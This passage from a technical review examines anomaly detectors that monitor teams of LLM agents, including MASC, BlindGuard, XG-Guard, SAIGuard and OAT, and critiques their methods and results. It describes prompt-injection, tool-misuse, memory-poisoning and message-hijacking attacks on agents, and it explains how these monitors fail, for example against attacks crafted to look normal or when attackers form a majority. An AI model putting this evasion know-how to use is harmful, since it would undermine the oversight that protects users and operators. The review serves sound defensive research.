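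The target includes the next agent's role, but the formula does not give the predictor that role as an input, so part of the residual is error in predicting which agent acts next. In a team with a fixed order, the predictor can learn the order and this part should shrink. If a manager agent chooses who goes next, an unusual but sensible choice raises the anomaly score even when the output is correct.

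### How MASC learns the prototype

The prototype p is a vector of the same length as the predictions. It starts either as random numbers or as the average embedding of "pseudo-normal" steps, which a language model writes on request. During training, MASC updates it with attention, the weighting method that language models use to combine information from different words:

p ← softmax((pW_q)(X̂W_k)ᵀ / √d) X̂W_v

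X̂ is the list of predictions for one normal run, d is the length of each vector, and the three W matrices are trained. The formula compares p with every prediction in the run, turns the similarities into weights that add up to 1, and takes the weighted average of the transformed predictions. For a run of three steps, the weights might be 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, whereas a plain average would give each step a third. Training can therefore give less weight to predictions that are less informative about normal behaviour.

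The training loss for a run of T steps adds two terms:

L = (1/T) Σₜ ‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + λ (1/T) Σₜ (1 − cos(x̂ₜ, p))

The first is the squared prediction residual. The second is the cosine distance between each prediction and the prototype, and λ sets its weight.

MASC builds the prototype p from its predictions, while the second loss term pulls those predictions towards p. On its own, this term would allow the hypersphere collapse that Ruff and colleagues described. The first term works against collapse because a constant prediction fits real steps badly.

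In *Error Detection in Egocentric Procedural Task Videos*, Lee, Lu and colleagues (2024) had already learned prototypes of correct steps from error-free videos of people carrying out procedures. MASC uses a single prototype for all kinds of steps, which suits teams of agents whose normal steps resemble one another.

### What the anomaly score measures

Once an agent has acted, MASC computes the score

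s(t) = α‖x̂ₜ − xₜ‖² + β(1 − cos(x̂ₜ, p))

where α and β are weights that the builder chooses. The second term looks like a check on whether the step is close to the centre of normal behaviour, but it contains the predicted step x̂ₜ, not the observed step xₜ. The prediction depends only on the query and the history. Any two outputs that follow the same history therefore get the same value for this term, even if one is right and the other is nonsense.

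If the prediction is (0.8, 0.6), the prototype is (1, 0), and α = β = 1, the cosine between the prediction and the prototype is 0.8, so the prototype term is 0.20.

| Output | Prediction residual | Prototype term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.8) | 0.08 | 0.20 | 0.28 |
| (0, 1) | 0.80 | 0.20 | 1.00 |

The whole gap of 0.72 comes from the residual. A term that used the observed step would be 0.40 for the first output and 1.00 for the second, so it would help separate them.

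The prototype term lowers the residual needed to raise an alarm when the predicted step is unusual. If MASC raises an alarm above a score of 0.5, the residual in this example has to exceed only 0.30, whereas it would have to exceed 0.50 if the prediction pointed the same way as the prototype. This is useful if agents make more mistakes in unusual situations, but it also makes false alarms more likely when an agent correctly does something rare.

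The observed output affects the prototype term at the next step, because it becomes part of the history used for that prediction. A bad step could therefore raise the score of the step after it, even if another agent performed that step correctly.

### The early-step problem

Shen and colleagues added the prototype mainly for the start of a run, when there is little history to predict from. In the automatically generated runs they tested, which have at most ten steps, a considerable share of the errors occur in the first fifth of the run, when the predictor has only the query and perhaps one message.

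Since the prototype term of the score can't tell a good first step from a bad one, any help has to come through training. Suppose that all vectors have length 1, and let m be the average of the steps that normally follow a given history. The squared residual then averages 2 − 2(x̂ · m), and the loss is lowest when x̂ points in the direction of

2m + λp

If the history almost determines the next step, the possible next steps nearly coincide, so m has a length close to 1. With λ = 0.2, the prototype then has a tenth of m's influence. Early in a run, many different steps could follow, so they partly cancel out in the average and m is short. If its length is 0.1, the prototype has as much influence as m. The pull towards the centre is therefore strongest when the history is least informative.

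The predictor could learn m without the pull toward the prototype if it had plenty of training data. With only a few runs, its prediction for an unfamiliar query is likely to be poor, and the pull replaces part of that prediction with an average over all normal steps. The first prediction then lies near the centre of normal behaviour, so the residual is roughly the distance between the observed output and that centre. MASC therefore compares an early output with the prototype through the first term of the score.

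Keeping λ in training but setting β to zero when scoring would test this explanation. If the results stayed the same, the second term of the score would be unnecessary. Shen and colleagues instead removed the whole prototype mechanism, and report that performance fell, especially in early steps. They found that λ worked best near 0.2 on one half of the benchmark and near 0.3 on the half with earlier errors. This difference fits the explanation, but it is weak evidence because they also describe the results as stable across a wide range of λ.

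### Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs

The test data comes from Who&When, a dataset that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (a different team from the one behind AgentAlign) built to study which agent and which step cause a failure. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduces the dataset, which contains 184 failed runs by 127 multi-agent systems on questions from GAIA and AssistantBench, two sets of realistic tasks.

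An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each with roles and tools tailored to one question. Their runs, labeled "generated", have at most 10 steps. The other 58 runs come from Magentic-One, a hand-crafted team of five agents, and have between 5 and 130 steps.

Each run has one labelled step, the decisive error. An error is decisive if correcting it and adjusting the later steps accordingly would turn the failure into a success. If several errors qualify, the earliest is labelled. Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs, which took 84 hours in all, or about 27 minutes per run. They were unsure about 15% to 30% of their first labels and settled these through discussion.

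These labels are less suited to anomaly detection than to their original purpose. A run can contain several mistakes, but the benchmark marks only one as the error. If a detector gives a high score to another real mistake, or to a later step that repeats the first mistake, the evaluation counts this as a false alarm. MASC could therefore be better at finding mistakes than its reported scores indicate.

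### Detection results

Shen and colleagues tested MASC with and without the reference answer (the correct answer to the user's question). They compared it with three ways of prompting GPT-4o mini to find the error: giving it the whole log at once, having it go through the log step by step, and having it repeatedly choose the half that contains the error. They also trained two classifiers on labelled steps, one using a small sentence-embedding model from the BERT family and the other using Llama. The table shows each method's AUROC.

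| Detector | Hand-crafted, no answer | Hand-crafted, with answer | Generated, no answer | Generated, with answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, all at once | 0.472 | 0.450 | 0.322 | 0.303 |
| GPT-4o mini, step by step | 0.507 | 0.583 | 0.304 | 0.397 |
| GPT-4o mini, binary search | 0.519 | 0.548 | 0.220 | 0.244 |
| BERT classifier | 0.729 | 0.606 | 0.672 | 0.629 |
| Llama classifier | 0.658 | 0.631 | 0.654 | 0.655 |
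| MASC | 0.778 | 0.691 | 0.756 | 0.696 |

MASC has the highest AUROC in every column. It scored 77.84% on the hand-crafted runs and 75.62% on the generated ones without the answer, which is the realistic setting for live monitoring.

Some of the judges' scores are hard to believe. An AUROC of 0.220 is much worse than guessing, and reversing the ranking would raise it to 0.780, which beats MASC. GPT-4o mini is unlikely to be so reliably wrong, so the study may have converted the judge's answers into scores incorrectly. Some columns also seem to be mixed up. The step-by-step judge is reported to have named the right step in 15.87% of the hand-crafted runs, but there were 58 of those, and no whole number out of 58 gives that percentage. It matches 20 out of 126, the number of generated runs. These problems don't change MASC's own scores, but the comparison with the judges deserves little weight.

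MASC's step accuracy, the share of runs in which it named exactly the right step, is far less impressive than its AUROC. It was 20.79% on the hand-crafted runs and 21.72% on the generated ones, while Zhang and colleagues calculated that random guessing would give 4.16% and 19.06%. MASC is thus about five times as accurate as guessing on the long hand-crafted runs, but less than three percentage points better on the short generated ones.

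That result is hard to reconcile with an AUROC of 0.756. If the AUROC applied within each run, and the scores of decisive errors and other steps followed two equally wide bell curves, the decisive error would have the highest score in about half of all five-step runs. The discrepancy may arise because the AUROC pools steps from different runs and so partly reflects differences between runs, not just between steps within a run. Shen and colleagues do not explain how they calculated the AUROC or how MASC chooses a single step to name.

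The position of a step may also affect its score. In the generated runs, errors tend to come early, when the predictor has the least context and its residuals are probably largest. These steps could therefore score high because they are early, not because they contain errors. A rule based on position alone, such as always choosing the first step or the last, would be a useful baseline, but the study doesn't include one.

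The ablations, which remove one part of the system at a time, show that both parts contribute. Removing the reconstruction objective caused the larger drop. This was expected, because without that objective a constant prediction can satisfy the loss, and the score ignores the current output. The attention-updated prototype also beat centres found by K-means, a standard clustering method, in every setting. But the K-means centres are fixed, while MASC's prototype changes during training, so the gain may not come from attention. Comparing MASC's prototype with one that is trained directly, without attention, would test this.

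### Where the normal runs came from

Shen and colleagues describe MASC as fully unsupervised and say they train it only on normal runs. They used 20% of the runs in Who&When for training and the rest for testing. But every run in Who&When is a failure, and they do not explain how they got normal runs from it.

The training set may have consisted of whole failed runs, including the errors that MASC is supposed to find abnormal, which make up roughly one step in five of the generated runs. Or it may have left out the labelled errors, or included only the steps before them. Either choice would have required step labels, even though no error appeared in the training data. Successful runs from another source would avoid both problems, but the paper mentions none. By contrast, *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026), whose detector OAT is covered below, states that its training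 set contains only successful runs.

Labels may also have affected the choice of training settings. The team used random search and ended up with different settings for the two halves of the benchmark. They mention no separate validation set and do not say how they decided which settings were best. If they compared detection accuracy, they needed labelled errors.

The training set was a fifth of the benchmark, which is only about 12 hand-crafted runs and 25 generated ones. In the published pseudocode, training updates the weights once per run, so ten passes over the hand-crafted runs give about 120 updates of several million weights. The case for learning from normal behaviour is that normal data is abundant, but this experiment had very little of it.

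The small training set also explains much of MASC's advantage over the supervised classifiers. With one labelled error per run, each classifier had only about 12 or 25 examples of failure to learn from. The classifiers also received single steps in shuffled order, whereas MASC received the history. The largest gap, 8.47 percentage points over the BERT classifier on the generated runs, could therefore come from the history rather than the way MASC learns. A fairer comparison would give the classifier the same history. The result still supports the narrower but useful claim that a model of the usual course of a run can do better than a simple classifier when a team has only a dozen labelled failures.

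### Why the correct answer makes MASC worse

MASC was worse at finding mistakes when it was given the correct answer, which one would expect to help. Its AUROC fell from 0.778 to 0.691 on the hand-crafted runs and from 0.756 to 0.696 on the generated ones, and its step accuracy fell by about three points on both.

Shen and colleagues don't explain this, but the reason may lie in MASC's design. A language model that judges a step can compare it with the answer and notice a contradiction, but MASC makes no such comparison. If the answer is supplied as part of the query, which seems the most natural way, it only changes the embedding from which MASC predicts the next step. The agents did not know the answer, so it is little help in predicting what they would normally do next. With so few training runs, the extra information may act mostly as noise.

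The other results partly support this. The BERT classifier, which also works from embeddings, lost 12 points on the hand-crafted runs when it received the answer, while the Llama classifier barely changed. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments with GPT-4o, giving the step-by-step judge the answer raised its accuracy on generated runs from 15.31% to 25.51% but did not help on the hand-crafted ones.

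### Correcting the flagged step

When an output's score exceeds the threshold, MASC sends the output to a correction agent along with the query and the earlier steps. MASC tells the agent that an anomaly detector flagged the output as possibly wrong, and prompts it to either confirm the output or write a better version. The result replaces the original in the history that later agents receive. Because the correction agent can leave the output unchanged, the damage from false alarms is limited.

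The correction agent receives an alarm that something may be wrong, with no indication of what. *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, a survey of earlier research, found no reliable evidence that language models can correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone, but found that correction does work where reliable external feedback is available. MASC's alarm is external to the agent, but it is only a yes or no, and the detector is often wrong.

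Even so, task accuracy improved in all 24 combinations when Shen and colleagues added MASC to four ways of organising GPT-4o mini agents and tested them on six benchmarks of general knowledge, mathematics and programming. They give the average gain as 1.29 percentage points, although the gains in their table average 1.39. The largest was 3.15 points on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Some gains are too small to mean much individually. The smallest on the general-knowledge test, 0.56 points, is less than one of its 153 questions.

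Revising answers might help no matter which ones the detector picks. To test this, the researchers kept the correction step and changed the detector. On GSM8K, averaged over three team layouts, MASC improved accuracy by 2.46 points. The BERT classifier improved it by 0.49, while the Llama classifier and the step-by-step judge each lowered it by almost a point. This is the best evidence that MASC's choice of steps matters, but it isn't conclusive. The study doesn't report how often each detector triggered a correction, and a detector that triggers more corrections has more chances to spoil good answers. Running the correction agent on the same number of randomly chosen steps would settle this.

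It is also unclear which normal runs MASC learned from for these benchmarks. A predictor trained on web research in Who&When would probably have a high prediction error on every step of a mathematics problem.

### Later results

Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) published a revised version under the same title in July 2026. They report that the largest gain in AUROC without the reference answer is 7.8 points, down from 8.47 in the earlier version. They also report consistent gains on AgentErrorBench, which *AgentDebug* uses to test how well its framework locates faulty steps.

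In *ProMAS*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) compare MASC with their own detector, which tries to forecast errors before the agent acts and learns from labelled failures as well as successes. They report a step accuracy of 22.97% for ProMAS, 21.62% for MASC and 14.36% for guessing. These percentages fit a test set of 148 runs, so ProMAS is ahead by two runs. Even this lead is doubtful, because another table in the paper gives ProMAS a lower score on the hand-crafted runs, which would reduce its total to 21.62%, the same as MASC's.

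The comparison may not be an independent replication of MASC either, because when no reference answer is given, its scores for MASC on the two halves of the benchmark match the original ones to two decimal places. Zhao and colleagues do newly measure how early MASC raises its alarm, which was after 42% of the run on average.

The MASC paper also lists results for AgenTracer, a model fine-tuned to trace failures, which analyses the complete log after the run has ended. AgenTracer's step accuracy on the generated runs is 37.30%, compared with 21.72% for MASC. On the hand-crafted runs the two are practically equal, at 20.68% and 20.79%, even though MASC works without using any later steps. The benchmark has only 58 hand-crafted runs, however, so the tie could easily be due to chance. A newer collection, Who&When Pro, contains 12,000 failed runs, according to *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where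 Agents Go Wrong?* (2026), and would allow a much firmer comparison.

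## BlindGuard and XG-Guard, which look for the agent unlike its peers

BlindGuard and XG-Guard are designed for groups of agents that exchange answers over several rounds. They compare each agent with the others in the same run, whereas MASC compares each step with a prediction made from the run's history. If most of the group is behaving normally, an agent under an attacker's control should stand out. BlindGuard and XG-Guard give each agent an anomaly score, and the software then cuts off the agents with the highest scores.

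### A group of agents as a graph

A graph is a set of nodes joined by edges. Here each agent is a node, and each edge is a channel that carries messages from one agent to another. The agents may form a chain, a tree, a star with one agent in the centre, or a random network. Each node has features, usually the embedding of the agent's response. Graph anomaly detection looks for nodes whose features or connections do not fit the rest of the graph.

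In *G-Safeguard*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied this idea with full supervision, training their detector on runs in which every agent was labelled as attacked or not. The detector is a graph neural network, which updates each node's vector with information from the nodes that send it messages. After each round it estimates the probability that each agent is compromised, and the system deletes the outgoing links of the risky ones, so they can still write answers but other agents don't receive them.

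Miao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *BlindGuard*, kept the graph and the link removal but trained without labelled attacks.

### How BlindGuard scores an agent

A fixed embedding model turns agent i's response into a vector xᵢ. BlindGuard adds two more vectors, a weighted sum of the neighbours' embeddings and the average over all N agents:

hᵢˢ = xᵢ,  hᵢⁿ = Σⱼ Âᵢⱼ xⱼ,  hᵍ = (1/N) Σₖ xₖ

Â is the normalised table of links. A small network g_θ takes the three vectors, joined end to end, and produces the agent's final representation:

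zᵢ = g_θ(hᵢˢ ‖ hᵢⁿ ‖ hᵍ)

The group average hᵍ is the same for every agent in a run, so it can't separate them on its own. It gives the network something to compare each agent with. The anomaly score is the negative of the agent's average cosine similarity to the group:

s(vᵢ) = −(1/N) Σⱼ sim(zᵢ, zⱼ)

### Random noise in place of attacks

The network g_θ has to learn to separate sound agents from compromised ones, but its training runs contain no attacks. BlindGuard therefore picks some agents at random in each normal run and corrupts their embeddings:

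x̃ᵢ = xᵢ + α‖xᵢ‖ · εᵢ/‖εᵢ‖

The vector εᵢ comes from a Gaussian distribution, so its direction is random. α sets the size of the noise relative to the embedding, and Miao and colleagues used α = 0.8. In hundreds of dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any given vector, so the corrupted embedding has a cosine similarity of about 1/√(1 + 0.8²) = 0.78 with the original. Training then pulls the representations of uncorrupted agents together and pushes the corrupted ones away.

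This removes the need for labelled attacks, but using noise assumes that attacks move a response's embedding by a moderate distance. When Miao and colleagues varied α on a prompt-injection test, AUROC was 0.73 to 0.75 for values between 0.3 and 0.8, but fell to 0.52 at 0.03 and to 0.63 at 10. The exact value matters little within the good range, but finding that range requires a test with real attacks.

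Another difference is that an attacker's agent writes fluent sentences, while an embedding plus random noise is probably a vector that no sentence would produce. The network may partly learn to recognise such vectors, which would not help it detect real attackers. Miao and colleagues reply that their corruption takes meaning into account and is not plain random noise, but their formula draws the direction at random. They concede that an attack crafted to stay close to normal responses may go undetected.

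The BlindGuard paper applies the same peer-similarity score to the raw embeddings, with no trained network. On prompt injection, AUROC averaged over the four layouts was 0.70 for the raw embeddings and 0.79 for BlindGuard. On memory attacks, the averages were 0.73 and 0.75. Most of the detection therefore comes from comparing agents with their peers, and much less comes from training on artificial corruption.

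### How well BlindGuard works

In the main tests, three agents are compromised. A later paper that reuses the setup gives the total as eight. All the agents run on GPT-4o mini. In the prompt injections, the compromised agents push wrong answers to questions from CSQA (common sense), MMLU (academic subjects) or GSM8K (school mathematics). The tool attacks come from the InjecAgent dataset and are meant to make agents misuse their tools. The memory attacks put false information into the compromised agents' memories.

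BlindGuard's AUROC averages 0.79 over the 24 combinations of attack and layout, compared with 0.99 for G-Safeguard. It exceeds 0.80 in 11 of the 24, not in most cases as Miao and colleagues say. BlindGuard still does far better than general-purpose graph detectors. DOMINANT, a graph autoencoder that *MAADBench* also tests alongside BlindGuard, scored between 0.38 and 0.47 on prompt injection with CSQA questions.

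BlindGuard flags the three agents with the highest scores because the testers know there are three attackers, which an operator would not know. Miao and colleagues also connect this number to their calculation of AUROC, which is odd, since AUROC needs no cut-off. If they calculated it from the three flags and not from the full ranking, a value of 0.80 would mean that BlindGuard caught 75% of the attackers and wrongly flagged 15% of the other agents. They also tried a fixed score threshold, which worked about as well on chains and trees, but in the star layout, memory attacks succeeded 15.7% of the time instead of 9.3%.

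The attack success rate is the share of agents that behave maliciously or answer wrongly after three rounds of messages. For prompt injection on CSQA in the star layout, BlindGuard cut this rate from 50.3% to 22.0%, close to G-Safeguard's 19.3%. The rate can fall even when the detector flags the wrong agent. In one example, BlindGuard flagged the normal agent at the centre of a star, and the attack stopped because the outer agents could reach each other only through the centre.

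The results depend on the base model and the size of the group. With the small model Qwen3-8B in a random network, prompt injection succeeded 75.3% of the time without a defence, 46.0% with BlindGuard and 21.0% with G-Safeguard. With 50 agents, BlindGuard cut the success rate of memory attacks from 20.9% to 3.8%, but only three of the 50 were attackers, so normal agents formed a much larger majority.

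BlindGuard's best result is on an attack that was missing from the supervised detector's training data. Miao and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on prompt injections and tested it on memory attacks. Its AUROC averaged 0.61, compared with 0.76 for BlindGuard. Training on labelled attacks therefore helps a lot when the detector faces the same kind of attack again, but it can leave the detector worse than an unsupervised one on a new kind.

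### XG-Guard's two levels

BlindGuard compresses a whole response into one vector, so a short malicious instruction inside a long, ordinary answer may hardly change the vector. *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (Pan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tries to solve this with XG-Guard, which scores every response both as a whole and token by token. The paper calls the whole-response level the "sentence level".

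At this level, a graph neural network combines an agent's embedding with those of its neighbours, and XG-Guard adds the original embedding back so that the agent's own content does not get lost in the average:

hᵢˢ = GNN(xᵢˢ, A) + xᵢˢ

A is the table of links. The token level does much the same for each token, using a vector that combines the token, the whole response and the neighbours.

The reference for normality is the group's common theme, which is simply the average over the agents:

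pˢ = (1/N) Σᵢ hᵢˢ

This is a prototype, but XG-Guard computes a new one for every conversation from the agents it is about to score. An agent's response-level score is the distance between hᵢˢ and pˢ. Its token-level score is the average distance between its tokens and a token-level theme, pᵗ.

XG-Guard standardises the two sets of scores and combines them:

s = ŝˢ + Cov(ŝˢ, ŝᵗ) · ŝᵗ

The covariance deals with cases where a few striking phrases from the attackers pull the token theme towards them and make benign agents look abnormal at the token level. The scores at the two levels then move in opposite directions, so the covariance is negative and the formula reverses the sign of the token scores. Suppose an attacker scores 2 on the whole response and −1.5 on its tokens, and the covariance is −0.8. The combined score is 2 + (−0.8 × −1.5) = 3.2, whereas adding the two scores would give 0.5.

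This step is essential on tool attacks. Replacing it with a plain average of the two scores lowered AUROC from 0.99 to 0.48, well below the 0.91 that XG-Guard reached without the token level. But the formula always aligns the token scores with the response-level scores, so if the response-level scores are inverted, it will invert correct token scores to match.

To explain a flag, XG-Guard scores each token as Cov(ŝˢ, ŝᵗ) · dist(hᵢⱼᵗ, pᵗ) and highlights the highest-scoring tokens. In the published examples, it highlights phrases such as "should be accepted as accurate" and "find the personal details". It also highlights some punctuation marks, because the embedding model mixes information from nearby words into them. Pan and colleagues support the explanations with highlighted examples, not a measurement. A highlighted word is unusual for the conversation but not necessarily harmful.

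### Training XG-Guard by swapping themes

XG-Guard also trains only on normal conversations. It learns to match each agent with the theme of its own conversation and reject the theme of another, much as Trajectory Guard trains on plans taken from other tasks. Because a change of subject stands in for an attack during training, XG-Guard should be better at detecting an agent that starts asking for personal details than one that stays on topic but argues for a wrong answer.

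The swapped themes may have had little influence, since their weight in the training loss was between 0.00001 and 0.0001. Pan and colleagues also used different settings for different attacks. On CSQA, the weight and learning rate for memory attacks differ from those for prompt injection, even though the questions come from the same collection. An operator who doesn't know which attack to expect could not choose settings this way.

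Pan and colleagues ran all three detectors on the same attacks, again with GPT-4o mini and a limit of three flags. The table shows AUROC averaged over the four layouts.

| Attack | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection, CSQA | 0.779 | 0.897 | 0.996 |
| Prompt injection, MMLU | 0.832 | 0.932 | 0.990 |
| Prompt injection, GSM8K | 0.666 | 0.978 | 0.988 |
| Tool attack, InjecAgent | 0.858 | 0.992 | 0.994 |
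| Memory attack, PoisonRAG | 0.813 | 0.992 | 0.992 |
| Memory attack, CSQA | 0.743 | 0.938 | 0.958 |

XG-Guard closes most of the gap between BlindGuard and the supervised detector, G-Safeguard. The average attack success rate was 30.2% without a defence, 16.5% with BlindGuard, 11.1% with XG-Guard and 10.3% with G-Safeguard. XG-Guard's improvement over BlindGuard was smallest on the prompt injections with CSQA and MMLU questions, where a wrong answer can look much like a right one.

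### How both fared against SAIGuard

BlindGuard and XG-Guard can act only after an agent has responded, which is too late if the response included a harmful tool call. Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SAIGuard*, check messages before the agents process them. SAIGuard adds the incoming message to the receiving agent's vector and uses a graph neural network to simulate how its effects would spread. A decoder trained on benign runs then tries to reconstruct the resulting state of each agent and of the group. SAIGuard raises an alarm when a reconstruction error exceeds

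τ = median + 3 · 1.4826 · MAD

where MAD is the median absolute deviation of the errors on benign runs. This threshold needs neither labelled attacks nor the number of attackers. It does come from the training runs, which tends to set it too low. After an alarm, SAIGuard blocks or replaces the message, or asks the sender to write it again, and the agent stays in the group.

The tests used eight agents, three attacks and GPT-4o mini. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, averaged over four layouts. In communication hijacking, the attacker alters a message on its way between two uncompromised agents.

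| Attack | No defence | BlindGuard | XG-Guard | G-Safeguard | SAIGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | 19.3 | 12.5 | 9.1 | 9.4 | 8.5 |
| Tool attack | 54.1 | 28.1 | 17.5 | 18.1 | 9.6 |
| Memory poisoning | 51.2 | 39.8 | 39.0 | 39.7 | 3.4 |
| Communication hijacking | 14.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.3 | 0.0 |
| Average | 34.6 | 20.3 | 16.5 | 17.4 | 5.4 |

Most of SAIGuard's lead comes from memory poisoning. In this comparison, XG-Guard reduced the success rate of such attacks only from 51.2% to 39.0%, whereas its own paper reported a reduction from 22.3% to 4.3% on the same dataset. The large difference suggests that these success rates depend heavily on how researchers set up the attack.

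The comparison also gives SAIGuard an easier task, because it can inspect the malicious input and replace it with a harmless one, while the other three detectors receive only what the agents wrote afterwards. The test is also not independent, since some of the researchers behind SAIGuard worked on BlindGuard and XG-Guard too.

### When the majority is wrong

Pan and colleagues state that they assume most agents in a conversation are benign. BlindGuard's score depends on the same assumption. Suppose eight agents form two groups, with a similarity of 1 within each group and 0 between them. With five sound agents and three compromised ones, the sound agents score −5/8 and the compromised ones −3/8, so BlindGuard flags the right three. If the attackers compromise two more agents, the scores swap, and BlindGuard flags and cuts off the three agents that still have the right answer.

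Attacks can spread to most of the agents. *INFA-Guard* (2026) reports that after three rounds without a defence, 59.3% of agents were malicious or wrong on CSQA and 67.5% on InjecAgent. BlindGuard tries to catch attackers early by running straight after the first responses, before the agents have exchanged them. If a monitor misses the attackers in that round, most of the agents may be hostile later.

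A reference built in advance is less vulnerable to this problem. *When Agents Go Rogue* (Xu, Tan and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' activations with a prototype taken from earlier benign runs. The detector kept an F1 score above 0.90 with up to half of the agents compromised. Its performance fell when more than half were compromised, possibly because it keeps updating the prototype with agents it has just judged normal.

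### When the dissenting agent is right

A majority can also be wrong without any attacker. In BlindGuard's attack-free test on one set of CSQA questions, the undefended group's collective answer was wrong 10% of the time. Any agent that correctly answered the questions the group got wrong may have been the outlier. Agents that share a base model are likely to share its mistakes.

No test in these papers measures how often the detectors silence a correct minority, but Miao and colleagues describe a related failure. Their agents estimated the chance that a pupil would have to hand in his homework. BlindGuard flagged harmless agents that laid out the calculation differently or added their own assumptions. It missed malicious agents that stayed on topic and raised plausible doubts, for example that substitute teachers often collect homework too. The detector was responding to style and subject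 matter, which are only loosely related to whether an answer is right.

### When roles differ by design

In many practical systems, one agent plans, another searches and a third checks the result. Their outputs should differ, so an agent's distance from the group average is a poor indicator of whether it is compromised.

Xu and colleagues tested BlindGuard on agents running on the open-weight model gpt-oss-20b. Its AUROC averaged 0.80 over five attack datasets when the agents worked in shared rounds, similar to the result in the original paper. It fell to 0.52, barely better than guessing, when agents acted independently as their tasks became ready. Xu and colleagues attribute the drop to timing. Roles may also have contributed, because they describe the independent agents as having specialised prompts, while agents in shared rounds typically have the same one. But they also say that roles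 were identical in the two settings, so the test does not show how much timing and roles each contributed.

Cutting off an agent also does more harm when no other agent can do its job. In one of their tasks, five agents handle successive parts of a question, from finding the names in it to writing the final answer. Removing the links of agents that BlindGuard flagged reduced the share of runs that produced any final answer from 96% to 66%. Miao and colleagues had found almost no loss of accuracy in attack-free runs, but their agents all answered the same question, so the group could do without a few of them.

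Hu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Attacking and Defending Multi-Agent Collaborative Filtering Systems Through Connectivity*, adapted BlindGuard to a film recommender with two kinds of agent, one representing users and the other films. BlindGuard moderately reduced the spread of false content among user agents in most settings, but helped film agents little except when there were half as many films as users. Hu and colleagues suspect that it works less well on film agents because some films interact with many users and others with few, while every user agent handles the same number of films per turn.

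## OAT, which rebuilds the path of a successful run

OAT (One-class Agent Tracing) tries to identify the steps that caused a run to fail after the run has ended, whereas MASC scores each step during the run. Yeh, Zhu and colleagues introduced OAT in July 2026 in *Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success*. It learns only from successful runs how a language model's activations change between the query and the final answer, then gives high scores to the steps of a failed run that it rebuilds badly.

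### Finding the faulty step in a failed run

A monitor detects a failed run by comparing it with other runs, but to locate the faulty step it has to compare the steps within that run. Zhang and colleagues, who built Who&When, call the search for the responsible agent and step "failure attribution". A detector can be good at detection but bad at attribution. For example, an unusual request may raise the score of every step, so that the run stands out but no single step does.

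Who&When marks one decisive error per run, but Yeh and colleagues look for a set of steps that contributed to the failure. They count a step if it contains a hallucination, a wrong tool call or a mishandled tool error, and the agent does not correct the mistake later. They dropped the requirement that fixing the step alone would make the run succeed, because several mistakes often combine to cause a failure and annotators can rarely replay a run from a corrected step.

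Training requires no labels on individual steps, but someone has to establish which runs succeeded. The researchers ran Qwen3.5-27B, an open-weight model, on 203 tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark for agents that use tools. The same model judged each run against a list of required claims, and the researchers checked every verdict by hand. They counted 103 successes and 100 failures. They discarded 12 failures that the agent had not caused and labelled the faulty steps in the other 88, which served as the test set.

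### A run as a continuous path

OAT represents each step by activations from the last layer of Qwen3.5-27B, averaged over the tokens the agent wrote in that step. These activations also depend on the query and the earlier steps, so the same words can produce different vectors at different points in a run. Principal component analysis, which keeps the directions in which the data varies most, reduces each vector to 64 numbers. The reduced vector is written hₜ for step t and h_Q for the query.

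OAT treats these vectors as samples from a continuous path. The query is at time 0 and the last step is at time 1, so step t of a run with T steps is at uₜ = t/T. Step 5 is at 0.5 in a ten-step run and at 0.25 in a twenty-step run.

A neural ordinary differential equation (neural ODE) is a simple model of such a path. A hidden state z starts from the query, and a small neural network f gives its rate of change at every moment:

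z(0) = g₂(h_Q),  z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) dv,  ĥ(u) = g₁(z(u))

Here g₁ and g₂ are trained linear maps, and ĥ(u) is the rebuilt vector. Training minimises Σₜ ‖hₜ − ĥ(uₜ)‖² over the successful runs.

*Neural Controlled Differential Equations for Irregular Time Series* (Kidger, Morrill and colleagues, 2020) points out that the starting point fixes the whole solution of such an equation. The model therefore gives an agent only one path per query. But an agent that needs a company's revenue might search the web or query a database, and both could work. The model's path would fall between the two, as squared-error predictions do, so both good runs would get high anomaly scores.

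### Letting the observed run steer the path

Kidger and colleagues solved this problem with a neural controlled differential equation (neural CDE), in which the observed data drives the hidden state. OAT draws a smooth curve X through the step vectors and their times, and uses the slope of that curve:

z(u) = z(0) + ∫₀ᵘ f(v, z(v)) (dX/dv) dv

The network f now produces a matrix, which converts each movement of the observed run into a movement of the hidden state. If the agent chooses the database, X bends that way and the rebuilt path can follow. The anomaly score is the squared distance between the actual vector and the rebuilt one:

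eₜ = ‖hₜ − ĥ(uₜ)‖²

The model can copy errors because the observed run contains them too. Suppose the vectors have only one dimension, f always equals 1, and z starts at X(0). Then z(u) = X(u), so the model copies the run exactly and every step scores zero, whether sound or faulty. Kidger and colleagues show that neural CDEs can easily represent such copying, which they count as a strength. OAT's training loss also rewards it, because copying rebuilds successful runs perfectly.

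An autoencoder without compression has the same weakness. OAT probably avoids it because a small network trained on about 80 runs learns to reproduce only the movements that are common in those runs. If so, the method depends on an imperfect fit, and a closer fit could make it worse at finding errors. One could test how serious the problem is by planting an error in a successful run and measuring how far the rebuilt path shifts towards it.

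On MCP-Atlas, at least, steering did more good than harm, since every measure got worse when Yeh and colleagues replaced the neural CDE with a neural ODE. OAT also beat a recurrent network that predicts each step from the earlier ones, which they take as evidence for modelling runs in continuous time. However, the recurrent network never receives the step it has to predict, while OAT's curve passes through that step and all later ones, so OAT's advantage may come from having access to those steps.

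### The gate

Runs from an unfamiliar system can produce slopes unlike any in the training data, which may push the hidden state off course. OAT therefore has a gate, a small network q that multiplies each component of the slope by a number between 0 and 1:

dX̃/du = q(dX/du) ⊙ dX/du

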